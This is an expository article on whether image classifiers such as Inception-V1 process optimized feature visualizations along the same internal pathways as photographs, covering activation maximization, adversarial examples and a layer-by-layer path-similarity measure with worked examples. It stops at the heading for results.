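# Whether neural networks process optimized visualizations along the same pathways as natural images

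## Feature visualization and the assumption behind it

Feature visualization is a method for studying what the individual parts of a neural network respond to. Researchers use it mostly on networks that classify images. They pick one part of the network, and a program alters a synthetic image in small steps until that part responds strongly. They then treat the finished image, also called a "feature visualization", as a picture of what the part does. For example, an image full of feathers suggests that the part detects feathers.

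Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues write in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024) that feature visualizations underpin many of researchers' intuitions about how neural networks work internally. Neuroscientists have borrowed the method, and some authors have proposed using it to audit AI models. But these visualizations are not photographs, so using them to explain how a network processes photographs, its usual input, requires an assumption. Stating that assumption exactly requires some knowledge of how a classifier works.

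### From pixels to activations

An image classifier turns one set of numbers into another. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels is 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, and the output is one score for each category in the network's repertoire. Between the two lie layers of units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products and a constant b, and replaces a negative total by zero:

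u(x) = ReLU(w · x + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The resulting number is the unit's activation for that image. (The last layer leaves the total unchanged, even if it is negative.) During training, an algorithm runs the network on labeled photographs and repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that favors the correct label. The weights stay fixed after training, so a given image always produces the same activations.

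Most layers of a classifier are convolutional. In these layers, the network applies the same set of weights, called a filter, to small patches of the layer below at positions all across the image. The resulting map of activations, called a channel, records where the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. Papers on the subject often use "neuron" for a whole channel and sometimes for a single position in it. Geirhos and colleagues use "unit" for either a channel of a convolutional layer or a single neuron of a layer that has no maps.

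Their main experiment uses Inception-V1, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced as GoogLeNet in *Going deeper with convolutions*. Its first layer applies 64 filters, each 7 × 7 pixels, at every second pixel, which gives 64 maps of 112 × 112, or 802,816 activations. Later layers have smaller maps and more channels. The middle of the network consists of nine "Inception modules", each of which runs filters of several sizes side by side and stacks the resulting channels; the first module stacks 64, 128, 32 and 32 channels into 256. The last module outputs 1,024 maps of 7 × 7. The network averages each map down to one number, and the final layer combines these numbers into 1,000 scores. Szegedy and colleagues count 22 layers because they include only those with weights, while Geirhos and colleagues also count the sub-steps and get 138.

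The 1,000 scores are the activations of the class units, one for each category. A last step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to one. Geirhos and colleagues chose class units because training has tied each one to a known label, which makes them useful for checking an interpretability method. With an inner unit, researchers have to investigate what it responds to.

The categories and the photographs come from ImageNet, a collection that had grown to 14,197,122 labeled images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition built on it, which used 1,000 of the categories. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), the classes include animals, plants, foods, tools and environments. The organizers gathered photographs from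 Flickr and other search engines, and people labeled each one by hand. The 2014 edition had about 1.2 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Inception-V1 won that year. Seven trained versions combined left the correct label out of their five best guesses for 6.67% of the images, and a single version did so for 10.07%. Newer networks have classified images more accurately for years, but interpretability researchers still commonly study Inception-V1 because its units have been examined almost one by one.

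Much of that work comes from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020). *Zoom In* reports edge and curve detectors in the early layers and detectors for floppy ears or wheels in later ones. A companion article, *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020), sorts the 1,056 channels of the first five layers into families. The first layer mostly detects color contrasts and edges at particular angles. Lines and tiny curves appear in the third layer, small circles and triangles in the fourth, and patches of fur, object boundaries and crude heads in the fifth. Later units draw on earlier ones. For example, a small-circle detector takes strong input from curve detectors in the layer before, and a car detector takes input from wheel and window detectors. On this account, a photograph of a dog activates edge detectors, then fur detectors, then snout and ear detectors, and finally the dog units.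 The evidence for this account comes partly from feature visualizations, though also from photographs and the weights themselves.

### Activation maximization

The procedure behind the pictures is older than Inception-V1. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, named it activation maximization and wrote it as an optimization problem:

x\* = arg max f(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

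Here f(x) is the activation of the chosen unit on the image x, and "arg max" means the input at which f is largest. The condition ‖x‖ = ρ fixes the magnitude of the image (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values). Without such a limit, increasing the contrast could raise the activation indefinitely.

For a unit in the first layer, the optimal image can be calculated exactly. The unit's activation before the ReLU is w · x + b, which, among all images of magnitude ρ, is largest at x\* = ρw/‖w‖. This image is the unit's own filter, rescaled to magnitude ρ, and it shows everything about the unit except the scale of the weights and the constant b. Deeper units have no such formula because their activations depend on the pixels through many layers of sums and cut-offs, so the program has to search for an image.

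The search is a loop. It begins with an image of random noise. The program runs this image through the network, reads off f(x), and computes the gradient ∇f(x), a list that gives, for every pixel value, how fast the activation would change if that value rose slightly. It then moves every pixel a small step in the favorable direction,

x ← x + η∇f(x),

where η sets the size of the step, and runs the new image through the network again. In the version of Erhan and colleagues each step ends by rescaling the image to the average magnitude of the training examples, and the loop stops when the activation no longer rises by much. Training relies on the same kind of gradient with the roles exchanged: there the images stay fixed and the weights move, while in activation maximization the weights stay fixed and the image moves. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via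 Feature Visualization*, state the same problem for classifiers without the condition on magnitude.

A visualization of a class unit can maximize either the class's score before the softmax or its probability after it. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), the article that set the standard form of the method, recommends the score, because the easiest way to raise the probability is often to lower the scores of competing classes. The resulting image has little to do with the class of interest.

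### Why the bare loop needs help

On a large classifier, the plain loop produces images that look like static. The chosen unit responds strongly to them, but a person can make out little or nothing. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert call the result "a kind of neural network optical illusion" and relate it to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies them. They say they do not fully understand where the fine-grained patterns come from, but one source they identify is the layers that skip positions or pool neighboring values, which create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

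Two remedies became standard. One is to describe the image by its Fourier components instead of its pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, slow ones for broad areas of light and color and fast ones for fine grain. The program adjusts the strength of each wave after scaling them so that all frequencies carry equal energy, so a step of the same size changes the fine grain less than it would in pixel terms. It also separates the color channels, which tend to rise and fall together in photographs. The objective and the range of possible images stay the same, but the outcome differs. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) attributes this to the problem having many local solutions, since changing the description alters how large a region of starting points leads to each one. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not settle whether the Fourier description only speeds up the search or also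 steers it toward different images.

The other remedy is to disturb the image before every step. Their program shifts it at random by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, and it does so afresh at each of 2,560 steps. A pattern that excites the unit only when it lines up exactly with the pixel grid gains nothing from this treatment on average. A pattern that still works after a small shift or turn keeps growing. Written out, with F⁻¹ for the conversion from waves z to pixels and τ for a random disturbance, the problem becomes

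z\* = arg max f(τ(F⁻¹(z))),

which is the notation of *Feature Accentuation* (2024), a paper on a variant that starts from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues generated their images with Lucent, a software library that implements this standard recipe, in 512 steps.

A stronger constraint is to blur the image at each step, which suppresses noise but also suppresses genuine edges. A generator trained on photographs can confine the search to realistic images and gives the most photographic results, but it is then unclear how much of the picture comes from the network under study and how much from the generator. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert place all these options on a scale from weak to strong. Stronger constraints keep the visualization closer to how the network works in real use, but are more likely to introduce misleading correlations.

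All of these devices act on the image, and none involves the activations in the layers between the pixels and the chosen unit. They can make an image easier for a person to understand without constraining how it excites the unit.

### What the originators claimed

Erhan and colleagues reasoned that a pattern that excites a unit maximally "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". They tested this on small networks trained on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 patches of natural images. They ran the optimization from nine random starting images per unit, and most runs ended at roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because the mathematics does not guarantee a single peak. They also fed each unit's optimal pattern to the other units and found that the patterns were mostly specific to the unit they came from. On 20 × 20 patches, however,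 the runs no longer ended at the same pattern, and the researchers thought it might be unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a high-level unit for large images. They did not require the patterns to resemble the training data. Restricting pixel values to the range of the digit images made the results worse, and they doubted that such a strict constraint was necessary.

The 2017 article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also argues that optimization improves on collecting the photographs that excite a unit most, because it separates the causes of the unit's response from things that only tend to accompany them. Suppose a unit's top photographs all show dogs on lawns. The unit could be responding to the fur or to the grass. Optimization starts from noise, which contains neither, and adds only what raises the activation, so if fur appears and grass does not, fur is the more likely cause.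 *Zoom In* makes the stronger claim that feature visualization "establishes a causal link".

The loop shows that certain patterns make the unit fire, at least in the image where they occur, but not whether the unit fires at photographs for the same reason. Olah and colleagues pair the visualizations with photographs, which they think test how a neuron behaves in practice. The companion overview compares a visualization to a variable name in a computer program, a convenient label that need not capture all of a neuron's behavior. The 2017 article describes a unit whose visualization, with eyes and downward curves, suggested the tops of dog heads. Further images, optimized to differ from one another, suggested fur texture in general, and the photographs that excited the unit included one of a spoon with a similar color and texture. The article concludes that feature visualization by itself "will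 never give a completely satisfactory understanding".

### The assumption

These caveats are mostly that a picture may show one thing that excites a unit and omit others. Geirhos and colleagues raise a different concern. The 2017 article opens with the claim that feature visualization lets us see how GoogLeNet "builds up its understanding of images over many layers", and those images are photographs. A picture can explain how the network processes photographs, they argue, only if the network processes the picture in much the same way. A good picture for the class unit "cat" should contain typical cat features and therefore activate many of the same earlier units as photographs of cats do. The picture may differ from photographs in color and fine texture, and so in the activations of the earliest layers, as long as the activations are similar again in the layers that respond to parts and whole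 objects.

Neither the 2009 report nor the 2017 article states this condition, and their weaker claims do not need it. An optimized image can correctly show what excites a unit most, whatever happens in the layers before that unit. The condition becomes necessary when someone takes the image as evidence of what the unit does with natural images. It can be tested, because the activations of every layer are available. When an optimized image and a photograph both strongly excite the same unit, one can compare their activations to see whether they do so through the same units in earlier layers.

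## How two images can excite the same unit by different routes

A unit combines many inputs into one number, so very different inputs can give the same output. Take a unit that receives two activations from the layer below: a, from a fur detector, and b, from a unit that responds to a repeated texture. Both weights are 1 and the constant is −1:

u = ReLU(a + b − 1)

A photograph of a dog with a = 3 and b = 0 gives u = 2, while an optimized image with a = 0 and b = 9 gives u = 8. The optimized image contains no fur, but its higher u would make it seem a much better example of whatever the unit detects. Equal activations would not show that two images excite the unit by the same route either, since every pair with a + b = 3 gives u = 2.

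An image's path, or route, to a unit is the pattern of activity in earlier layers through which the image drives that unit. In the toy case, removing an input shows that the two images take different routes. When input a is set to zero, the dog photograph's activation drops from 2 to 0, while the optimized image still gives 8.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) works through a slightly larger circuit. Three ReLU units feed a score, which is their sum, and a positive score means class A. One natural class-A input activates only the first unit, at 0.25, and another activates only the second, at 0.5. Two natural class-B inputs activate none of the units, so the third unit is inactive for all four inputs. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the class-B inputs activates only the third unit, at 0.5. The score then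 equals that of the second class-A input, although the two have no active unit in common. The paper calls this a "hidden pathway". The intervention changes activations inside the network, not an image, but any image that produced those activations would have the same effect.

Geirhos and colleagues have built networks whose visualizations are unrelated to their behavior on photographs, so separate routes are possible. Only experiments can show whether ordinary trained networks have them, but there are reasons to expect gradient ascent to find them where they exist.

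### Why gradient ascent leaves the natural routes

Gradient ascent changes each pixel in proportion to its effect on the chosen unit. While u is above zero, its gradient is ∇a + ∇b, where a and b are its two inputs. If these gradients are at right angles, a small step of size η raises a by about η‖∇a‖² and b by about η‖∇b‖². An input that is three times as sensitive to the pixels therefore grows nine times as fast.

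The search can increase b alone, because the fur detector has its own threshold. It starts from random noise, where nothing is arranged like fur, so the detector's output a and its gradient are both zero. If the noise happens to give b = 1.2, then u = 0.2 and the step increases only b. The search can end at a = 0 and b = 9 without fur ever appearing in the image.

Nothing in the objective counts against this outcome. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out what an objective that did so would look like. Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images and s(x) the activation under study. Of all the distributions of images that reach a given average activation, the one that departs least from natural images is

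q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

where β sets the weight of the activation and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. (The measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions.) Suppose that images like the dog photograph make up one in a thousand natural images, and images like the optimized one only one in a billion. At β = 1 the higher activation favors the optimized image by a factor of e⁶, about 400, but its rarity outweighs that and the dog remains some 2,500 times as likely. Above β ≈ 2.3 the order reverses. Plain activation maximization corresponds to a β so large that rarity no longer matters. Constraints such as blurring take the place of p(x) only roughly, and Zhou and colleagues point out that they can introduce artifacts of their own.

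The images a network assigns to a class can also vary in far more directions than photographs of that class do. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and ran gradient ascent on the log-probability of a class until the network gave that class a probability above 90%, constraining only the range of the pixel values. They then estimated the number of directions in which the resulting images vary, using the participation ratio (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction, and equals the number of directions if they share it evenly. For a ResNet-50, a more recent classifier than Inception-V1, the ratio was more than 130,000 for the generated images of one class, out of 150,528 available dimensions, and about 20 for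 photographs of a class. The larger figure is partly due to the starting noise, which already varies in every direction. But it also means that the search could reach the class while leaving most of that variation in place, without coming near a photograph.

A network can respond to such images partly because training adjusts a weight only when the input it multiplies is active. If the toy unit has adjustable weights, it computes ReLU(w₁a + w₂b − 1), and the training step for w₂ is proportional to b. If b is zero in every training photograph, w₂ keeps the random value it had before training. A texture detector that is useful elsewhere in the network will be active in some photographs, though its activation may never reach 9. Training then constrains the unit's response only over the range that photographs cover, and beyond that range a ReLU unit's response continues in a straight line.

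Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a version of this. Their training data have d dimensions but vary in only d − ℓ of them. The network has m hidden units, k of which are active on a given input. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the gradient of the output in the ℓ unused directions has a magnitude of at least

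√(kℓ / 2md)

With half the units active and half the directions unused, that is about 0.35, however long training lasts. Under further conditions, a small change in the unused directions flips the network's decision. Smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights during training, weaken the effect. The theorem covers two-layer networks in which only the first layer learns. Photographs do not lie exactly in a flat subspace, but they come fairly close. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 3,072 pixel values each, 98 directions hold 90% of the variance.

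### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are the best-studied case of an optimized input that redirects a network's processing. They are made in almost the same way as visualizations, except that the optimization starts from a photograph and has a strict limit on how much the pixels may change. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use activation maximization to make adversarial examples.

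Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, offer a mechanism. A layer often represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, and h is the layer's list of activations, the network's reading of feature j is

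vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. A photograph activates few features at once, which keeps the sum small. An optimized change can activate many together, in combinations that photographs never produce. Twenty features of strength 1, each with an overlap of 0.15, add up to a reading of 3 for a feature that is absent.

In small networks for which Stevinson and colleagues could derive the best possible attack, gradient ascent found attacks that closely matched it, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be the same direction). Attacks on larger image classifiers with a deliberately narrow layer had the structure the theory predicts. Stevinson and colleagues regard superposition as sufficient for vulnerability to these attacks, but not necessary.

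*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) followed the redirection through the layers by comparing the activations of CIFAR-10 images in each layer with the average activations of every class. Ordinary photographs came steadily closer to the average of their own class, while adversarial versions began near the right class and drifted toward a wrong one. A ResNet-18's output was correct for 4.9% of the adversarial images, while a procedure that flags suspicious images and classifies them by a vote among three middle layers was correct for 46.1%. The attack targeted only the final output, so one that also targeted the middle layers might succeed more often.

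Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, studied literal paths through small networks of on-off gates. They measured how much two images share the same open paths from input to output. After standard training on handwritten digits, an adversarial attack raised this overlap between ones and sevens more than a hundredfold.

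Unlike these attacks, a feature visualization has to keep exciting the unit when it is randomly shifted and rotated, which rules out many fragile patterns. But optimization can also change the whole image, so it can excite the unit by routes that the attacks' barely visible changes could not reach.

In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimized masks that decide which parts of a photograph to keep, based only on the class score and the size of the kept area. They also identified the channels behind the network's prediction on the intact photograph by switching off one channel after another until the class probability had halved. With those channels off, the optimized masks kept 79% of their score on one network and 82% on another, while masks from established methods kept between 36% and 46%. Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference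 to any of the masks. The optimized masks had therefore evidently raised the score largely through other channels. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that setting channels to zero can itself put a network into an unnatural state, but this applies to every method they compared.

### Photographs also take several routes

An image that excites a unit by a different route from one photograph's is not necessarily abnormal. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, observed that a class unit for "grocery store" has to respond to rows of produce as well as to a storefront seen from the parking lot. For a given class, they recorded the 4,096 activations that each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs caused in the layer just before the class units. They compressed these lists to two dimensions and used the result to sort the photographs into ten groups. They then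 averaged 15 photographs from the middle of each group and started activation maximization from that blurred average instead of from noise.

The visualizations differed by group. Those for the "bell pepper" unit showed single red peppers, piles of them, and green ones on the plant, while those for "movie theater" showed rows of seats and facades at night. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that a search from noise doesn't specify the kind of pepper, so different areas of the image develop fragments of different kinds. That could explain the jumbled colors and parts in many visualizations. The researchers chose to use ten groups, so the number of groups doesn't show how many routes a unit has. But the groups come from activations one layer below the unit, so they differ in route as well as appearance.

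In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) sorted photographs by route more directly. For each unit in the second-to-last layer of several ResNets, they took the 100 photographs that excite it most. They estimated how much each unit in the layer below contributed for each photograph, then split the photographs into two groups by these contributions. Although the split used only these contributions, it separated hairy dogs from mazes, lipsticks from boars, and printed letters from orcas. According to a separate image model, the groups were more visually uniform than groups based on activations.

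In ResNet-50, only a few hundred of the 2,048 units clearly responded to more than one kind of thing, and most appeared to respond to just one. But this count is based on how different the photographs look, so it would miss a unit that similar-looking photographs excite by two routes.

Cutting connections gives stronger evidence of separate routes than sorting does. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) studied a ResNet-50 channel that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflower. The average contributions from the layer below had a cosine similarity of only 0.47 between the two classes. They made two copies of the channel and removed from each the connections that mainly served the other class. One copy then responded to clocks and barely to cauliflower, and the other did the reverse. Across all the channels they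 split this way, the copies averaged 114% and 125% of the original activation for their own class and slightly below zero for the other. Hesse and colleagues selected channels with a similarity below 0.5, so their results do not show how common such channels are.

A fair test therefore has to compare an optimized image with the whole range of natural routes. Give the toy unit a third input c, from a letter detector, so that u = ReLU(a + b + c − 1). Dog photographs give (a, b, c) = (3, 0, 0) and printed pages give (0, 0, 3). These routes share no active inputs, so a test that used only dog photographs as its standard would classify printed pages as abnormal. The average of the two, (1.5, 0, 1.5), is also a poor standard, because no photograph produces it. The test should instead check whether the optimized image differs from the photographs by more than they differ from one another. The image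 with (0, 9, 0) does, since it excites the unit through b, which is zero for both kinds of photograph. An image with (8, 0, 8) is harder to judge, because each active input belongs to a natural route but the combination is unusual. The visualization of the clock-and-cauliflower channel is a similar case, since it shows parts of both objects in one picture and photographs hardly ever combine them.

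## How path similarity is measured

Geirhos and colleagues test whether a visualization activates its unit through the same pathway as natural images by comparing its activations with those of photographs in every layer of the network. They also measure how similar the activations are for two photographs of the same class and for two photographs of different classes, and use these two values as reference levels.

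The idea of comparing paths came from a network that the researchers had deliberately manipulated. A small classifier inside it recognizes whether the input is a photograph or a visualization. A photograph's signal reaches the last unit through one intermediate unit while a second stays at zero, and a visualization's signal goes through the second while the first stays at zero. The activations one layer before the last unit show which intermediate unit carried the signal, but the last unit's own activation does not. In an ordinary network the paths would partly overlap, so the comparison needs a number for how much of a path two images share.

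### From paths to correlations

Geirhos and colleagues treat the network as a graph of units, with arrows that all point from the image toward the output. They define a path as a part of this graph that starts at the units of the first layer and ends at one chosen unit. A path can include many units in each layer, so it is rarely a single line.

In the simplest version, every unit is either on the path or off it, and gets the value 1 or 0. Two images then give two lists of ones and zeros for each layer, and the correlation between the lists measures the overlap. If a layer has n units, of which p lie on one path, q on the other and k on both, the correlation is

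r = (nk − pq) / √(pq(n − p)(n − q))

In a layer of 100 units with 20 on each path, two unrelated paths would share about 4 units by chance. Sharing exactly 4 gives a correlation of 0, sharing 12 gives 0.5, and sharing all 20 gives 1. A correlation of −1 is possible only if every unit in the layer lies on exactly one of the two paths.

The definition does not specify how to decide which units are on a path. Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, had proposed a rule for this to detect adversarial examples. They start at the class unit with the highest score and multiply each of its inputs by the corresponding weight. They then keep the smallest set of inputs whose products add up to at least a given share of the unit's total. For example, if the share is half, the total is 10 and the products are 4, 3, 2 and 1, they keep the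 first two inputs. They repeat this step for every unit they keep, layer by layer, until they reach the image.

Qiu and colleagues then merged the paths of all the correctly classified training images in each class. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, they calculated the Jaccard coefficient of two merged paths, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged about 0.5 for two different digits, but only about 0.35 for comparisons involving the digit 1, which has an unusual shape. The Jaccard coefficient doesn't correct for chance overlap. In the 100-unit layer, two unrelated paths would share 4 of the 36 units that appear in either, so their Jaccard coefficient would be 0.11, while their correlation would be 0.

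Geirhos and colleagues avoid a threshold by using the activations themselves instead of ones and zeros, so a strongly active unit no longer counts the same as a barely active one. But the comparison now includes every unit in a layer, even those that don't contribute to the chosen unit's activation, which limits what we can learn about a path from this measure.

If aₗ(x) is the list of activations that image x causes in layer l, the path similarity of images x and y in that layer is

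sₗ(x, y) = ρ(aₗ(x), aₗ(y))

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. In a convolutional layer the list has a separate entry for each channel at each position. A dog on the left of one photograph and a dog on the right of another can therefore excite the same channel and still match poorly.

Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the values. One ranks the activations in each list and computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks. If no two values in a list are equal, this simplifies to

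ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a unit's two ranks and n is the number of units. The result is 1 if both images put the units in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The short formula fails for the output of a ReLU, where many activations are exactly zero. Equal values then share the average of the ranks they occupy, and the calculation has to go through the Pearson correlation.

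Geirhos and colleagues chose Spearman correlation because they wanted to know whether two patterns of activity are similar, not whether they are linearly related. Ranks also suit this comparison because visualizations usually cause much larger activations than photographs, and a few extreme values can dominate a Pearson correlation but not a rank correlation.

### Three comparisons and a common scale

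For each layer, Geirhos and colleagues average the path similarity over three kinds of pairs:

- s_same, for two photographs of the same class, such as two cats
- s_diff, for photographs of two different classes, such as a cat and an airplane
- s_vis, for a photograph of a class and a visualization of that class's unit

The highest similarity expected of a good visualization is s_same. This level will fall well short of 1, because no two photographs have the same pose, background and lighting. The level for unrelated images is s_diff, which need not be zero, since a cat and an airplane may both appear against a blue sky.

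The raw numbers are hard to compare across layers because both reference levels change from one layer to the next. A value of 0.3 could be as high as photographs ever get in one layer and no better than an unrelated image in another. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescale s_vis to obtain the normalized similarity:

normalized similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

A value of 1 means that visualizations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another. A value of 0 means that visualizations resemble those photographs no more than photographs of some other class do. The measure can also fall outside this range. It is negative if visualizations match the photographs less well than images of other classes do, and exceeds 1 if visualizations match the photographs better than the photographs match one another.

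The calculation requires photographs that the unit is supposed to respond to. For a class unit, these are the photographs labeled with its class, but someone would have to choose them for an inner unit, and a low score could then mean that the choice was wrong. Class units also come last in the network, so all the other layers can be compared.

Photographs of a single class may follow several routes, as those of bell peppers and movie theaters did. The averages partly account for this because each comparison is between two individual images, not between an image and a blend of routes that no photograph follows. Suppose half the photographs of a class follow one route and half follow another. A typical photograph then matches about half of its class well. A visualization that follows either route does too, so its normalized similarity is about 1.

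The score is distorted when the photographs of a class split unevenly between routes. Suppose 80% take one route and 20% the other, and photographs on different routes are no more alike than photographs of different classes. Two random photographs of the class then share a route with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A visualization that follows the common route perfectly would score 0.8/0.68, or about 1.18, and one that follows the rare route perfectly would score 0.2/0.68, or about 0.29. A low score can therefore mean that the visualization shows a less common variety of the class, although this is unlikely to explain a score near 0 unless the variety is very rare.

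### An example with five units

In a layer of five units, a photograph of a cat might cause the activations (5, 4, 3, 2, 1). The table compares three other images with this photograph. Each list of activations contains the numbers from 1 to 5 once, so the activations can be used directly as ranks.

| Image | Activations | Σd² | Spearman | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another cat photograph | (4, 5, 3, 1, 2) | 4 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
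| Visualization of the cat unit | (4, 2, 5, 1, 3) | 14 | 0.3 | 0.87 |
| Photograph of another class | (4, 3, 1, 5, 2) | 16 | 0.2 | 0.85 |

For the visualization, the differences in rank are 1, 2, −2, 1 and −2. Their squares add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 14/120 = 0.3. On its own, 0.3 might suggest that the visualization partly follows the cat's path. But the unrelated photograph already reaches 0.2, and the second cat reaches 0.8:

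(0.3 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) ≈ 0.17

The visualization has covered only about a sixth of the distance from an unrelated photograph to another cat.

The last column gives the cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of corresponding activations divided by the product of the two lists' magnitudes. All three values are high, and the 0.87 alone could suggest that the visualization and the cat are processed in nearly the same way. The normalized value is again about 0.17 (before rounding), because in this example the two measures differ only in their zero point and scale. This simple relationship does not hold for real activations, but Geirhos and colleagues repeated their analysis with both cosine similarity and Pearson correlation and reached the same conclusion.

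A single extreme activation can make the Pearson and Spearman correlations differ. Both were 0.3 when the visualization drove the third unit to 5. If it drives that unit to 50 instead, the Spearman correlation stays at 0.3 because the order of the units does not change, but the Pearson correlation drops to 0.02. With the other two images unchanged, the normalized similarity based on Pearson would fall from 0.17 to about −0.30.

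Five units are far too few for a real comparison. Correlations between unrelated orderings of five units average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the gap between 0.3 and 0.2 could easily be due to chance. For 802,816 independent values, the standard deviation would be about 0.001. The real figure is larger because neighboring positions in a channel tend to have similar activations, but chance agreement within one pair of images is still a minor concern in large layers. The choice of images and classes creates more uncertainty.

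### Images, classes and pairs

Geirhos and colleagues applied the test to all 138 layers and sublayers of Inception-V1. The largest is the first convolution, which produces 802,816 values per image. Ranking and correlating those values for two images took about a third of a second.

Measuring similarity is fast for one pair of images but not for all of them. The classes form 499,500 pairs, and each pair of classes gives 2,500 pairs of photographs, because each class has 50 validation photographs. Across 138 layers, that makes 172,327,500,000 comparisons for s_diff alone. Geirhos and colleagues calculated that these would take about 1,800 years at three per second. Their estimate assumes that every layer is as slow as the largest one, so the true figure would be lower, but still too high to be practical.

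The experiment used 10 randomly chosen classes, with 10 visualizations generated for each. It excluded every photograph that the network misclassified, on the grounds that such a photograph is not an example of what the class unit responds to. This probably makes the standard somewhat stricter, since the remaining photographs are more typical. The network's top prediction is correct for 69.1% of the validation photographs, which would leave about 35 of the 50 in an average class.

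Even then, they computed the Spearman and Pearson correlations for only every tenth pair of photographs from the same class, every hundredth pair from different classes, and every fifth pair of a photograph and a visualization. They used every pair for cosine similarity, which is much faster to compute because it involves no ranking.

These uneven fractions produce samples of similar size. With 35 photographs per class, 10 classes contain 5,950 same-class pairs, 55,125 different-class pairs, and 3,500 pairs of a photograph and a visualization. The subsamples would have roughly 600, 550 and 700 pairs per layer. Averages over several hundred pairs are fairly stable, so skipping pairs probably reduced precision only slightly. Testing only 10 of 1,000 classes and a single network matters more. Geirhos and colleagues note that the results might differ for other networks.

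### From the averages to a curve

The result is a curve of normalized similarity across layers, averaged over classes. Geirhos and colleagues processed the data in two ways before plotting it and also published the unnormalized values.

They left out the few layers in which s_same and s_diff differed by less than 0.01, because dividing by so small a gap magnifies every error. If the two levels were 0.305 and 0.300, an error of 0.005 in s_vis would shift the normalized similarity by 1, the full distance between an unrelated class and the same class. With the gap of 0.6 from the five-unit example, the same error would shift it by less than 0.01. The cutoff removes only the worst cases, since at a gap of 0.01 the error still causes a shift of 0.5.

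They also smoothed the curve by replacing each layer's value with the average over a window of seven layers. This reduces the remaining noise, but it also blurs real differences between neighboring layers. If visualizations followed the natural route in one layer but in none of the nearby ones, the peak would shrink to a seventh of its height. The curve can show roughly where in the network similarity rises or falls, but not the exact layer.

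A shaded band extends one standard deviation above and below the curve, with the standard deviation smoothed over five layers. Geirhos and colleagues describe the band as a rough visual guide that does not by itself indicate statistical significance. A standard deviation measures how widely values scatter, while a significance test depends on how precisely their average is estimated. More data makes that estimate more precise but leaves the scatter about the same. The average can therefore be reliably above 0 even when the band includes 0, and a band that excludes 0 does not prove that the average differs from it.

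Treating the hundreds of pairs as separate samples would not give a valid test either, because they are not independent. Each photograph appears in many pairs, and the ten visualizations of a class all come from the same unit and the same procedure. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* discusses this error and recommends that researchers report the number of independent samples separately from the number of observations. For a claim about class units in general, the independent samples are the ten classes. A suitable test would compute one normalized value per class and examine how much the ten values vary.

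*Feature Accentuation* later reused the method with several changes. It covers 50 random classes of the validation set and all 1,751 photographs in them that Inception-V1 classified correctly, about 35 per class. It measures similarity with Pearson correlation. Because its optimized images start from photographs, the comparison leaves out each image's correlation with its own starting photograph, which would be trivially high.

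One of its plots shows the difference s_vis − s_same instead of a ratio. The difference has no small denominator to magnify errors, so the curve needs no smoothing. The shaded band shows the standard deviation across the 50 classes. But the difference has no lower reference level. In the five-unit example it would be 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, and a reader would need the value for the unrelated class to see that this is most of the 0.6 gap between that class and another cat.

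## What the test found in standard networks

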